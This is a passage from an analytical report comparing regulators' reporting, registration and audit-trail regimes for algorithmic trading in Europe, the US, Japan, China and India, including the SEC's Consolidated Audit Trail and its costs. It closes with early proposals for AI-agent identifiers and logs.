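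The FCA's new rules take effect on April 3, 2028, and reduce the number of fields to 52. They also remove 7 million financial instruments that trade only on EU venues and exempt foreign exchange derivatives, which British regulators already see in other reports. FCA (2026) expects the annual cost to fall to about £385 million. PwC cites the FCA's estimate of £148.8 million in one-off costs for the version it proposed in November 2025. Firms should recover that in about a year and a half if the savings are as large as the FCA expects.

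ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach*, published in July 2026, estimates that three EU reporting regimes together cost between €1 billion and €4.2 billion a year. Two of these regimes cover derivatives and securities lending, among other things, so the total is not comparable with the FCA's.

The range is wide because ESMA scaled up answers from a small sample of firms, using three methods that differed in the weight they gave to banks, investors, ordinary companies and market operators. The highest figure came from using the answers without weights, which could exaggerate the total if the sample was unusual. Even so, the estimated saving if firms reported each transaction once for all three regimes was between 22% and 24% under every method.

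That amounts to between €250 million and €1 billion a year. Building the system would cost between €0.9 billion and €3.6 billion, which ESMA expects the industry to recover in three to four years. The new system could be in place in the second half of 2031, according to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*.

ESMA attributes the cost of reporting mainly to frequent rule changes, duplicate reports under different regimes, and reconciling two parties' reports of the same trade, and less to the amount of data. This suggests that dropping the algorithm codes would not save much. Once a firm has built a system to report trades, leaving out half the fields does not halve its costs.

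Neither regulator has chosen to drop the codes. ESMA lists several fields that national regulators should stop concentrating on, such as the type of an option and whether a sale was short (of shares the seller did not own). The algorithm fields are not on the list.

The FCA went further and decided that a venue reporting for a foreign firm will no longer have to identify a person who made a decision. The venue will instead use a new code that means only that a person was responsible. If an algorithm made the decision, the venue must still identify it. An algorithm code contains no personal data, so keeping it avoids at least one of the foreign firms' objections.

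### The regulators' case for keeping the data

Some firms wanted much larger cuts. MFA (2026), which represents investment funds, asked the FCA to exempt fund managers from transaction reporting and leave it to the banks and brokers that execute their trades. If both sides report the same trade, one report can look redundant.

The FCA refused, saying that reports from fund managers were critical for monitoring markets, the firms themselves and financial stability. Many trades also have a party outside Britain that does not report to the FCA, so the other party's report may be the only one the FCA receives. The FCA offered firms an easier way to let a broker report for them, but most of the firms that responded thought this unworkable, partly because they would have to pass sensitive data to the broker and agree on who was liable for mistakes.

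Both regulators say they use the data extensively. The FCA consults transaction reports every day, and its market abuse investigations often need several years of them. ESMA credits systematic analysis of such data with making European markets safer and more resilient. These judgments come from the data's main users, who do not pay most of the cost of producing it. The judgments also concern the reports as a whole, and a regulator could learn a good deal from prices, times and clients' names without looking at an algorithm code.

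The better argument for the codes is that they are hard to recreate later. A regulator that needs a trader's name can ask the firm, and the FCA is prepared to rely on that for foreign firms. But a firm that never recorded which program sent each order might be unable to identify the program several years later. Even people's identifiers will stay on many orders. Some respondents wanted venues to stop collecting them altogether, but the FCA kept the requirement for firms that file their own transaction reports, because the matching details help it link those reports to the order book.

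## Registering algorithms and the people behind them

European regulators can ask a firm what its algorithm codes refer to, but they keep no central list of algorithms. Regulators elsewhere have set up registers, or tried to, but disagreed about what to include. The CFTC wanted to register trading firms but gave up in 2020. FINRA registers the people who design trading programs. Japan registers high-speed trading firms, China collects reports on accounts that trade by program, and Indian exchanges approve algorithms one at a time.

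### The CFTC's plan to register trading firms

In the two years to October 2014, automated systems were on at least one side of more than 60% of the US futures trading that the CFTC examined. Some of the firms behind this trading had never registered with the CFTC, because they traded their own money and handled no customers' funds or orders. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), known as Regulation AT, proposed requiring these firms to register.

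The CFTC relied on an old category. In 1992 Congress had required the registration of "floor traders", people who trade for themselves in a pit or "other place" that an exchange provides. The CFTC at first applied this only to physical trading floors, but in 2015 it argued that an electronic platform could be such a place too. It quoted a futures industry magazine that had announced the return of the pit when traders began moving their computers close to the exchange's.

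A firm would have had to register as a floor trader if it traded only for itself, used algorithms, had direct electronic access to an exchange and held no other CFTC registration. The CFTC estimated that about 100 proprietary firms traded by algorithm in its markets, and some of those were already registered. The proposal had no speed test, so firms would have had the same duties whether their programs were slow or fast.

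The register would have listed firms rather than programs, mainly to give the CFTC authority over those firms. Each firm would have had to limit the size, price and frequency of its orders, test its programs, and send the exchanges an annual report on its controls. The CFTC argued that a fault at a single firm could disrupt the whole market, whether or not that firm had customers.

### The dispute over source code

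The most controversial clause concerned source code, the text programmers write to create a program. Each firm would have had to keep a repository with copies of the code in use and a record of changes. As LexBlog explained, the repository would have been subject to a general record-keeping rule that let any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department inspect a firm's records on request.

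Until then the government had needed a subpoena to get source code, according to DTN's *CFTC Proposes Automated Trading Rule* (2015). Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner, said he knew of no other industry in which the government had such easy access to a firm's intellectual property and future strategies. WilmerHale's *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015) adds that firms could often negotiate the terms on which the agency received and held their code. They would have lost that ability. The code was many firms' most valuable asset, and a rival who obtained it could copy the strategy or trade against it.

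The argument for access to the code was that it had replaced the records investigators used to rely on. Traders in the pits wrote their orders on paper tickets and trading cards, and the rules required some of these to be written in non-erasable ink. When a program makes the trading decisions, its code is the closest equivalent to those notes. The CFTC could already inspect a registered firm's other records without a subpoena, and it was not obvious why code should be treated differently.

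Whether a firm keeps its old code may matter more than who can read it, though both sides concentrated on the latter. A subpoena is useless if the firm has overwritten the version that sent the orders. The CFTC could have required firms to preserve old versions while still needing a subpoena to read them, which would have answered much of the objection about property. That proposal would still have met resistance, since commenters opposed the preservation rules as well as the access.

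The CFTC's revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), would have required staff to have either a subpoena or a vote of the commissioners to obtain source code. It covered only firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day. Giancarlo still objected that the commissioners' vote bypassed the protections of a subpoena. He became acting chairman in January 2017, and the proposal went no further.

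### The principles that replaced Regulation AT

On June 25, 2020, the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the proposal, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). The CFTC's official notice, *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), also ruled out the proposal's main ideas, which were to register new classes of traders, obtain source code without a subpoena and prescribe detailed risk controls. Chairman Heath Tarbert criticised the assumption that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading, and thought a list of controls drawn up in 2015 would have stayed fixed while markets changed. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the source-code clause "likely unconstitutional".

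At the same meeting the CFTC proposed three principles for exchanges, which it adopted in December 2020. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to every electronic order, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT* (2020), the exchange's measures have to be reasonable, but it isn't automatically liable if a disruption happens anyway. The principles apply equally to orders from people and from programs.

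Rostin Behnam, who voted against both the withdrawal and the principles, doubted that exchanges would have to do anything new. He pointed to the autumn of 2019, when the volume of data from trading in Eurodollar futures reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange increased its penalties for excessive messages and cut off repeat offenders. Behnam thought compulsory limits could have prevented the episode. Perhaps they could have, but the exchange evidently knew which firms to penalise, so the episode is a better argument for risk controls than for a register.

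### FINRA's registration of developers

Since January 2017, FINRA has required its member firms to register anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares, and anyone who supervises that work day to day. These people must pass the Series 57 exam, which American share traders also take.

FINRA wanted each firm to have someone who understood the strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the program would comply with the rules. A junior programmer who implements someone else's design does not have to register. Developers at an outside software company do not have to register either, because the rule applies only to people who work for or with a member firm.

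The CFTC's proposal would have let a firm decide who was competent to design its programs. FINRA's rule makes particular people accountable, and they can lose their registration. But the register shows a person's qualifications and employer, not which programs that person designed. A supervisor who noticed a strange order could not look up its designer and would have to ask the firm.

### Registration in Japan and reporting in China

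Japan has registered high-speed traders since April 2018 and defines them largely by their equipment. A firm must register if a computer makes its trading decisions automatically and the firm shortens the time its orders take to reach the exchange, for example by placing a server in the exchange's data centre. The firm gives Japan's Financial Services Agency an outline of its strategies and reports later changes. A firm based abroad needs a representative or agent in Japan.

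Brokers in Japan are not allowed to accept high-speed orders from unregistered firms. This makes brokers gatekeepers, because traders can't easily reach the market without one. The regulator therefore doesn't have to search for unregistered traders one by one.

China's rules on program trading in shares took effect in October 2024. An investor must report to a broker before starting program trading, and the broker checks the report and passes it to the exchange. The report covers the account, the source of its money and any borrowing, the type of strategy, and the trading software and its developer. It also states the highest rate at which the account will send orders, so the exchange can compare this with the account's later activity. The investor must update the report after a significant change.

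Detailed exchange rules followed in July 2025. They classify an account as high-frequency if it sends at least 300 orders and cancellations in one second, or at least 20,000 in a day. Such an account must also report the location of its servers, the results of system tests and its plans for a system failure. Exchanges can charge it higher fees.

### How Indian exchanges approve algorithms

India already required brokers to get an exchange's permission for each algorithm. By 2025, many ordinary investors also wanted to automate their trading through an application programming interface (API), which lets a client's software send orders to a broker. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), set out how they could do so.

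Most retail investors get their algorithms from software companies, which SEBI calls algo providers. SEBI does not regulate these companies directly, but a provider must get onto an exchange's approved list, and the broker must make its own checks before working with the provider. Legally, the provider acts as the broker's agent. The broker alone handles investors' complaints about algorithmic trading, and it is responsible for every order that comes through its API.

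The exchange gives each registered algorithm a unique identifier, which appears on all its orders. A provider can use the same identifier with several brokers, according to Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*. The European system lacks a shared identifier because each firm makes up its own codes. If a popular algorithm went wrong in India, the exchange could see that the faulty orders at different brokers had a common source. It could then use a "kill switch" to stop orders with that identifier without stopping the brokers' other business.

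SEBI classifies algorithms by whether users can see their logic. Users of a "white box" algorithm, such as one that buys 100 shares every ten minutes, can see the rules and could reproduce the results. If the logic is hidden, the algorithm is a "black box", and its provider must register with SEBI as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on the algorithm and confirm to the exchange that the report exists.

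The rules for the two kinds also differ when the code changes. The broker must ask the exchange to approve any modification to an approved algorithm, but a black box must be registered again as a new algorithm each time its logic changes. A supervisor can therefore tell which logic produced a black box's past orders.

### Ten orders a second

Investors who write their own algorithms need to register a program only if it sends more than 10 orders a second to one exchange, a threshold that the National Stock Exchange (NSE) published in May 2025. They may share a registered program only with their spouse, dependent children and dependent parents. Brokers have to monitor the rate as orders arrive and reject any orders above the threshold that do not come from a registered algorithm.

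Orders from slower programs still carry a tag. NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) explains that every order from a client's API counts as algorithmic, and that unregistered programs use a standard code of twelve 4s followed by a thirteenth digit. Because many investors' programs share this code, it shows that an order was automated but not which program sent it.

The exchange depends on the broker's access controls to identify the investor. Each client has a unique API key and connects from a static IP address, a fixed internet address that the broker has approved in advance. The client can change it at most once a week. Providers' algorithms must run on the broker's own servers, which gives the broker more control over them.

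Brokers can easily enforce a limit on orders per second, but such a limit doesn't account for how long a program keeps trading. A program that sent nine orders a second throughout the NSE's 6.25-hour trading day would send about 200,000 orders without needing registration. In China, the same program would reach the daily threshold for high-frequency trading in about 37 minutes. The per-second limit also applies to each investor separately, so a thousand people running copies of one script could each stay below it while together sending thousands of orders a second.

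### Delays and the position in late 2026

The framework took effect eight months after the planned date of August 1, 2025. SEBI had wanted detailed standards by April 1, but the NSE published its standards on May 5, and the exchanges issued their operating instructions on July 22, ten days before brokers had to comply. SEBI postponed the start to October 1, but the exchanges were still issuing clarifications and changes in the second half of September, and most brokers said they needed more time.

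In a circular of September 30, SEBI (2025) let brokers that were ready go ahead. The others had to apply to register a retail product and at least one algorithm by the end of October, finish registering the product and a few algorithms by the end of November, and join a test session by January 3, 2026. A broker that missed these dates could not take on new retail clients for API trading from January 5. The rules have applied to all brokers since April 1, 2026. In *What are the new SEBI rules for retail algo trading*, the online broker FYERS told clients that from that day it would reject orders from any address it had not approved.

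On November 20, 2026, the NSE issued a circular warning brokers and providers not to classify ordinary investors as "tech-savvy" to give them access through a static IP address. Clients who use a provider's ready-made algorithm do not qualify for the exemption for people who write their own programs, according to Akila News' *શેરબજારમાં અલ્ગો ટ્રેડિંગના નિયમો બદલાયા* (2026). The label is probably attractive because a "tech-savvy" client can run a program outside the broker's servers and, below the threshold, without registering it.

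Brokers must now get a signed undertaking from each such client. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reports that the client confirms eligibility and gives up the right to use the exchange's complaints process for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. A broker that fails to get the undertaking may pay ₹5,000 per client, up to ₹100,000, so one with 2,000 misclassified clients would pay no more for the missing undertakings than one with 20. The exemption is getting harder to police now that a language model can write a trading program for someone who can't code.

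SEBI may further adjust the compliance burden on brokers. Its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said in October that it was considering rules that vary with a broker's size, client exposure and reliance on technology, according to IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026).

### Thresholds, vouching and changes to the code

| Regime | What is registered or reported | What it covers | When the program changes |
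|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation AT, 2015 version (withdrawn) | Trading firm | Algorithmic trading for the firm's own account with direct access | Firm records the change in its code repository |
| FINRA | Designer and supervisor | Algorithmic strategies for shares | A registered person takes responsibility for significant changes |
| Japan | Trading firm | Automatic decisions sent over a fast connection | Firm reports changes of strategy |
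| China | Account, strategy and software | Program trading, with extra duties for high-frequency accounts | Investor updates the report after significant changes |
| India | Algorithm and its provider | All providers' algorithms, and clients' own above 10 orders a second | Exchange approves the change, and a changed black box becomes a new algorithm |

A register of firms needs little maintenance, because a firm's entry stays valid when its programs change. A register of algorithms is more informative but goes out of date faster. SEBI tried to limit registration delays by telling exchanges to publish how long registration takes and to offer a fast track for simple types, such as algorithms that only carry out an order. It also left the exchanges to specify which changes need new approval. That is hardest to decide for a program that adjusts itself to new data, since its behaviour can change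 without anyone editing the code.

Each regime also relies on somebody to vouch for the program. FINRA relies on a qualified employee, while China and India rely heavily on the broker, who knows the client and can block the orders. Liability gives an Indian broker a reason to be careful, but the broker also earns money when clients trade, and SEBI allows it to share subscription fees and commission with the provider. SEBI requires brokers to disclose these charges and avoid conflicts of interest. The NSE's warning about "tech-savvy" clients suggests that not every broker has been strict.

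The public part of the Indian register contains little detail. NSE's *Algo Provider* (2026), a notice from January, provisionally adds Modern Algos to the list. It gives the company's Hyderabad address and phone number and states that the company offers both white and black boxes, but it does not describe any of the algorithms. SEBI told the exchanges to protect investors' strategies with measures such as non-disclosure agreements and encrypted submissions. The provider keeps the research report for a black box, so an exchange can recognise and stop the algorithm's orders without holding a full account of how it works.

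## The Consolidated Audit Trail and its costs

Rule 613, which the SEC adopted in July 2012, required the exchanges and FINRA to build and run a single database of orders in US shares and options, called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). They took twelve years to complete it. CAT can follow an order through several brokers and exchanges, which no earlier American system could do reliably, but it has cost far more than the SEC predicted. In November 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and take over the database.

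### From the 2016 plan to full operation

The SEC approved a plan for the CAT on November 15, 2016. Early the next year the exchanges and FINRA hired Thesys Technologies, a trading technology company, to build it. The exchanges had until November 2017 to start reporting but took a year longer, and in 2019 a FINRA subsidiary called FINRA CAT replaced Thesys. The SEC responded to the delays with its *Proposed Amendments to the National Market System Plan*, under which exchanges that missed a series of deadlines would recover less of their costs from brokers.

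Brokers began reporting in 2020, in five phases. FINRA kept its older audit trail running until it was satisfied with the accuracy of the new one. It wanted errors in no more than 5% of brokers' reports as first submitted, and 2% after corrections, for at least 180 days. It closed the old system on September 1, 2021. The exchanges and FINRA told the SEC on July 15, 2024 that the CAT was complete.

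### What brokers and exchanges report

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), which opened a review of the whole system, explains that brokers and exchanges must report each time they receive or create an order, send it to another firm, change it, cancel it or execute it. Futures are still outside the system.

Most clocks that firms use to time these events must stay within 50 milliseconds of official time. For clocks used only for manual orders, the limit is one second. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the SEC's latest proposal would keep the same limits and require firms to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day.

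Two clocks that meet the 50-millisecond limit can differ by 100 milliseconds. A fast program can place and cancel an order in less time than that, so investigators cannot always tell from the times alone which of two firms acted first. They also need to know which records belong to the same order.

### One order through two brokers and an exchange

Suppose a dentist in Ohio asks her online broker on a Monday morning to buy 300 shares. The broker, Firm A, passes the order to a larger broker, Firm B, which sends it to an exchange. The exchange finds a seller for 200 shares, and the dentist cancels the rest. The main records would look roughly like this, with invented codes:

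| Who reports | Event | Firm's own order code | Code shared with the other firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Receives the customer's order | A-17 | |
| Firm A | Sends the order to Firm B | A-17 | R-501 |
| Firm B | Receives the order from Firm A | B-88 | R-501 |
| Firm B | Sends the order to the exchange | B-88 | R-940 |
| Exchange | Receives the order from Firm B | X-3 | R-940 |
| Exchange | Trades 200 shares | X-3 | |
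| Exchange | Cancels 100 shares | X-3 | |

No code appears in every row. FINRA CAT finds R-501 in both brokers' reports and concludes that A-17 and B-88 are the same order. It uses R-940 to add the exchange's records, then assigns one new code to the whole chain. This method, which the SEC calls a "daisy chain", lets every firm keep its own numbering.

The firms must report Monday's events by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, and FINRA CAT sends any errors back to them by noon. If Firm B had typed R-510 instead of R-501, the chain would break between the two brokers, and Firm B would have until 8 a.m. on Thursday to fix it. Regulators can see the raw records on Wednesday morning. The corrected and linked history is due at 8 a.m. on the following Tuesday, six trading days after the order.

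The CAT is therefore a tool for investigating trading afterwards. Nobody could use it to stop a runaway program.

Some firms complain about duplicate reporting. Firm B and the exchange, for example, both record the order that passed between them. The FIA Principal Traders Group, which represents firms that trade their own money, wants brokers to stop reporting orders and cancellations that they send to exchanges. That would reduce the work, but a mismatch between two reports shows FINRA CAT that one of them is wrong, and the SEC has asked whether accuracy would suffer with only one.

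Nothing in the chain identifies a program. If Firm B had used an algorithm to split the order, the CAT would record the pieces and the firm that sent them, but it would have no equivalent of the European algorithm codes. An investigator would have to ask Firm B which program split the order.

### How the CAT recognises a customer

The dentist may have accounts with several brokers, and the SEC wanted to see all her trading together. The 2016 plan would have linked her accounts by social security number, which identifies Americans to the tax authorities. Security experts and brokers disliked putting millions of these numbers in one database, so the exchanges developed a method that avoids this.

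Each broker converts the customer's social security number into another value and sends only that value to a separate, secured part of the system, which converts it into the customer's CAT code. The same number always produces the same code, so accounts at two brokers can be linked without either broker sending the number.

The method works less well for foreigners. A trader who shows one broker a passport and another a national identity card may get two codes and so look like two people.

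Until 2025 the CAT also held names and addresses. The SEC removed personal data in three steps:

- in March 2020 it let the exchanges stop collecting individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers;
- on February 10, 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of Americans;
- on January 13, 2026 it made these exemptions permanent, extended them to foreigners, companies and authorised traders, and let the exchanges delete the data they already held.

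A regulator that sees something suspicious under the dentist's code must now ask Firm A who she is. Such requests mostly go through the blue sheets, the old system the CAT was supposed to improve on, and brokers have ten business days to answer. The regulator is still much better off than in 2010, because it can see the full pattern of orders across all her brokers before it asks for a name, and may need only one request.

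### Who can search it

Staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA can query the CAT, but only for surveillance and other regulatory work. They need individual logins with multi-factor authentication, and the system records what they do. Private litigants cannot use it. An exchange may make commercial use only of the data it reported itself.

These restrictions matter because most exchanges are for-profit companies, and the CAT includes orders from their rivals' customers. The exchanges must keep other staff away from the data. The SEC is also concerned about misuse by regulators. In 2026 it asked for advice on how to stop anyone at the SEC or an exchange from using the CAT to monitor a person out of "personal, competitive, or political animus".

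### A budget several times the estimate

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than four times that.

| Estimate or budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| SEC's estimate, 2016 | $55.8 million |
| 2025 budget, as first approved | $248 million |
| 2025 budget, revised in May | $228 million |
| 2025 budget, revised in November | $188 million |
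| 2026 budget | $156 million |

The main reason is that the CAT receives far more data than planned. The 2016 plan anticipated 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. It received 109 trillion in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024, or more than 600 billion per trading day. Much of the increase comes from options, where market makers' programs update their prices whenever the underlying share moves. SEC staff counted about 8.8 billion options quotes on a typical day in January 2017 and about 244 billion by March 2025.

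The CAT cost less per record than the SEC had expected. The 2016 figures imply a cost of about $3.80 per million records, while the first 2025 budget, divided by the previous year's volume, comes to about $1.60. The planners wrongly assumed that machines would keep sending messages at roughly the 2016 rate.

The budget covers only the central database. Brokers also pay for their own reporting systems, and the SEC estimated in 2016 that the industry's total costs would be about $1.7 billion a year. Ten years later, the SEC was asking brokers what reporting costs them, so that estimate is hard to assess.

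### Cutting the data to cut the cost

Most of the savings since 2024 have come from processing less data or keeping it for a shorter time. In December 2024 the SEC reduced the processing of options market makers' quotes and let FINRA CAT move some older data to cheaper storage. In September 2025 the SEC relaxed the deadlines for linking orders and the requirements for reprocessing late records. In March 2026 it approved further cuts that had not fully taken effect when it opened its review in April. The exchanges also accepted a cap on spending.

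The SEC has also narrowed what firms must report. Until July 2030, it exempts market makers' spoken quotes on exchange floors, as well as floor brokers' spoken orders if firms also report them as electronic orders. In January 2026, it dropped the requirement to report electronic replies to price requests when the replies cannot lead to a trade without a further step, because it thought regulators would learn too little from them to justify the difficulty of collecting them.

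The change to data storage may matter most. The exchanges are now allowed to delete all CAT data after three years and options market makers' quotes after six months. Prosecutors filed their complaint against Sarao six years after his manipulation began. In a comparable case involving shares, the earliest records could be gone before anyone decided to bring charges, unless an investigator had saved a copy.

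Another cut removed large traders' identification numbers from the CAT. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, had pointed out that the SEC could use the database to find unregistered large traders by looking for customer codes whose trading exceeded the threshold but which had no identification number. A broker cannot do this check properly because it sees only the trades it handles. Now that the numbers are gone, the SEC is asking whether there is another way to find these traders.

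### What regulators have used it for

The clearest public example of an enforcement case is from December 2022, when the SEC accused Lawrence Billimek, a trader at a large asset manager, of telling Alan Williams about his employer's orders in advance so that Williams could trade first. The SEC put the profits at about $47 million and said its staff had used the CAT to uncover Williams's trades. The database suits cases like this well because no single trade looks unusual, and the evidence is how often one customer bought or sold shortly before a particular fund did.

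The CAT has also helped regulators reconstruct unusual trading. In January 2021 small investors drove up the share price of GameStop, a video-game retailer. Using CAT data, SEC staff reported that October that the number of accounts trading the share in a day had risen from under 10,000 to almost 900,000 during January. They could also identify purchases by short sellers, who had bet that the price would fall and were buying to limit their losses. These were a small part of all purchases, so a rush by short sellers could not explain why the price stayed high for weeks.

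Blue sheets alone could not have supported the same analysis of orders. It is less clear that the CAT made the work faster, though speed was a large part of the argument for building it. The GameStop report appeared almost nine months after the event, while the Flash Crash report appeared in under five. The two investigations had different aims, and the SEC may have spent much of that time on questions other than data, so the comparison proves little either way.

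A third use is research for new rules. In 2022 the SEC used CAT data to estimate that its proposal to make trading firms compete for small investors' orders in auctions would save those investors about $1.5 billion a year. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. SIFMA, the main trade association for brokers, complains in *Government in the Dark* that the use of CAT data in major rulemaking is "very problematic". Firms affected by a rule cannot query the database, so they cannot repeat the SEC's calculations. The SEC has asked whether it should release some of the data in such cases, and in how much detail.

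Regulators probably use the database more for everyday surveillance than for any of these, but there is less public evidence of this. The SEC says regulators use CAT records of changed and cancelled orders to investigate spoofing. The New York Stock Exchange told the SEC in 2025 that it needed the customer codes to meet its legal duties effectively. In its comments on the review, FINRA (2026) called the CAT's role essential.

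All of these are judgments by users of the system, who did not estimate how many cases would have failed without it. The Billimek investigation might have succeeded with older records, but more slowly. The SEC itself was undecided in April 2026, when it began its list of questions by asking which regulatory tasks require the CAT and whether another system could replace it.

### Privacy and the risk of a breach

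The American Securities Association (ASA), which represents smaller financial firms, has led the opposition to the CAT's collection of personal data. Its president, Chris Iacovella, called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", as Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*. The ASA worries about foreign hackers and about the American government, which could look through people's trades without a warrant.

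In July 2026 the ASA cited an investigation by the SEC's inspector general into leaked case files as proof of the danger (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*). The leaked files were not CAT records, so the lapse is evidence about the SEC's general care with data, which matters more now that the SEC wants to run the CAT itself.

Removing names made a breach of the CAT much less harmful to ordinary investors, though a thief could still learn how large funds trade. Converting social security numbers into codes also leaves some risk. There are at most a billion nine-digit numbers, so anyone who obtained the full method and its secret keys could calculate the code for each one and match the codes to customers.

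Removing names from the CAT has moved some of the risk to blue-sheet responses. One commenter told the SEC that a single response to a blue-sheet request could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. If regulators make more of these requests as a result, more of these files will exist.

Deleting data does less to answer the objection to surveillance. The ASA argues that collecting personal data violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. Even without names, the CAT records every investor's orders before anyone suspects wrongdoing, and its codes let a regulator follow one person's trading for years. The regulators' best reply is that they can detect a scheme spread over several brokers only by looking at all of them together. If they collected records only after they suspected wrongdoing, they would miss many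 of the patterns that should make them suspicious.

The current compromise is reasonable for that purpose. Searching for patterns rarely requires a name, and asking the broker for one creates a record that somebody can check later.

In a proposal that the SEC (2025) published in December, the exchanges went further and asked for views on abolishing the customer codes altogether to save money. Industry groups warned that if regulators could no longer follow a customer across firms, they would send brokers many more requests. Some of the companies that complain most about the CAT's cost therefore wanted to keep one of its more intrusive features, because losing it would cost them more.

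### Who pays, and who decides

The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the CAT, and each has one vote on the committee that runs it. Companies that own several exchanges therefore have several votes. FINRA complained in October 2025 that four such groups controlled 21 of the 27 votes and could impose costs on everyone else.

Brokers have a similar complaint, since they pay much of the bill but have only an advisory role. In September 2023 the SEC approved a funding model that split the audit trail's cost for each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange. The exchanges could pass their third on to brokers.

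The ASA and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged this in court. On July 25, 2025, the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit annulled the SEC's order. It found that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass on their entire share, and that it had relied on a 2016 economic analysis even though costs had since risen greatly. The ruling concerned the CAT's funding and did not abolish the database.

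The exchanges kept the audit trail running with reserves they had collected under the annulled order. Citadel asked the SEC in January 2026 to limit the size and use of such reserves. The SEC agreed that the question was important but concluded that neither the ruling nor the plan had forbidden the exchanges to spend the money.

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) approved a revised funding model on March 16, 2026. By March 24, the ASA and others had a new case before the same court. In May, an exchange owned by Cboe filed to charge brokers a fee to recover costs from before 2022 that it had not yet invoiced, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGX Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026).

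A separate class action in Texas, Davidson v. Atkins, goes beyond funding and challenges the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all. In February 2026 the judge granted the SEC's request to keep the case on hold until July 15.

### The plan to put the SEC in charge

Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chairman in 2025, has said the CAT's costs "ballooned beyond belief". The review he ordered drew hundreds of comments. In an August letter to the committee that runs the CAT, he said investors and firms wanted the SEC to take more responsibility for managing and funding it (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*).

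On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed repealing Rule 613 and adopting a new Rule 17a-26, which would require exchanges, FINRA and brokers to send substantially the same information directly to the SEC or a company it appoints. Congress would fund this through the SEC's budget.

The proposal has unusually broad support. SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe had all favoured funding through Congress, according to Legis1. SIFMA had also argued for a takeover in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, though it warned against savings that merely shift costs to brokers. The ASA welcomed the proposal too, which is a little surprising for a group so worried about government surveillance, since the government would own a database that until now has belonged to the exchanges.

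The argument for the change is mostly about incentives. At present, the SEC decides what the CAT must do, the exchanges approve the budget, and brokers pay a large share of it. If the SEC had to ask Congress for the money, it would have more reason to consider whether each requirement is worth its cost. But Congress could underfund the database for reasons unrelated to its usefulness.

After the change, investors would probably still bear most of the cost. By law, the SEC recovers its budget through transaction fees on the exchanges. The exchanges charge these fees to brokers, who pass them on to customers.

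Randall reports that the plan is meant to cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million, nearly two-thirds of the 2026 budget. Saving that much while collecting substantially the same data would be difficult, unless the figure includes cuts the exchanges have already made.

Another unsettled question is how exchanges would get access to a database they no longer own. They need the data to police their own markets, and Nasdaq and Cboe want every exchange to have equal access. The SEC asked in April whether for-profit exchanges should get free access if public money paid for the system, or whether the SEC should sell them licences.

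The public can comment until January 25, 2027. Atkins expected in August that the transition would last until late 2027. SIFMA has suggested that FINRA CAT could keep operating the database for the SEC.

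## The first proposals for agent identifiers, logs and registries

Researchers began to propose similar records for AI agents before the exchanges had finished the CAT. The early papers contain designs and hypothetical cases, not results from working systems, and several share authors. They borrow a good deal from finance, but the researchers also had to decide exactly what an identifier should identify, which European regulators had largely left to trading firms.

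### An identifier like a business registration

OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* suggests giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, with information about its user. The paper discusses harms that nobody can prevent in advance, such as a criminal using an agent to swindle a stranger. If investigators could reliably trace the agent to its user, the fear of being caught might deter some of these crimes. If the agent pays money into a bank account, the authorities could also look for the people with access to that account.

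In its white paper, OpenAI proposes keeping the identifier optional and allowing anonymity in many circumstances, to limit surveillance. But a bank, or a company that handles private data, could refuse to deal with an agent that had no identifier. In Japan, by comparison, the law requires brokers to turn away unregistered high-speed trading firms. OpenAI expects criminals to forge identifiers, as they do to pass identity checks in finance. It also acknowledges that identifiers would not help people harmed by an agent they never deal with, such as the victims of an attack that an agent helped a hacker write.

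Another idea comes from stock market circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price falls by a set amount. Agents' operators, or the data centres where the agents run, could shut them down automatically when some indicator of risk crossed a threshold, for example during a sudden influx of jobs from unknown accounts. To do that, they would have to know roughly which agents they were running.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

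*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan and eleven co-authors, proposes a fuller scheme to let authorities find out where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The scheme's three parts all rely mainly on operators, who can already see what their agents do.

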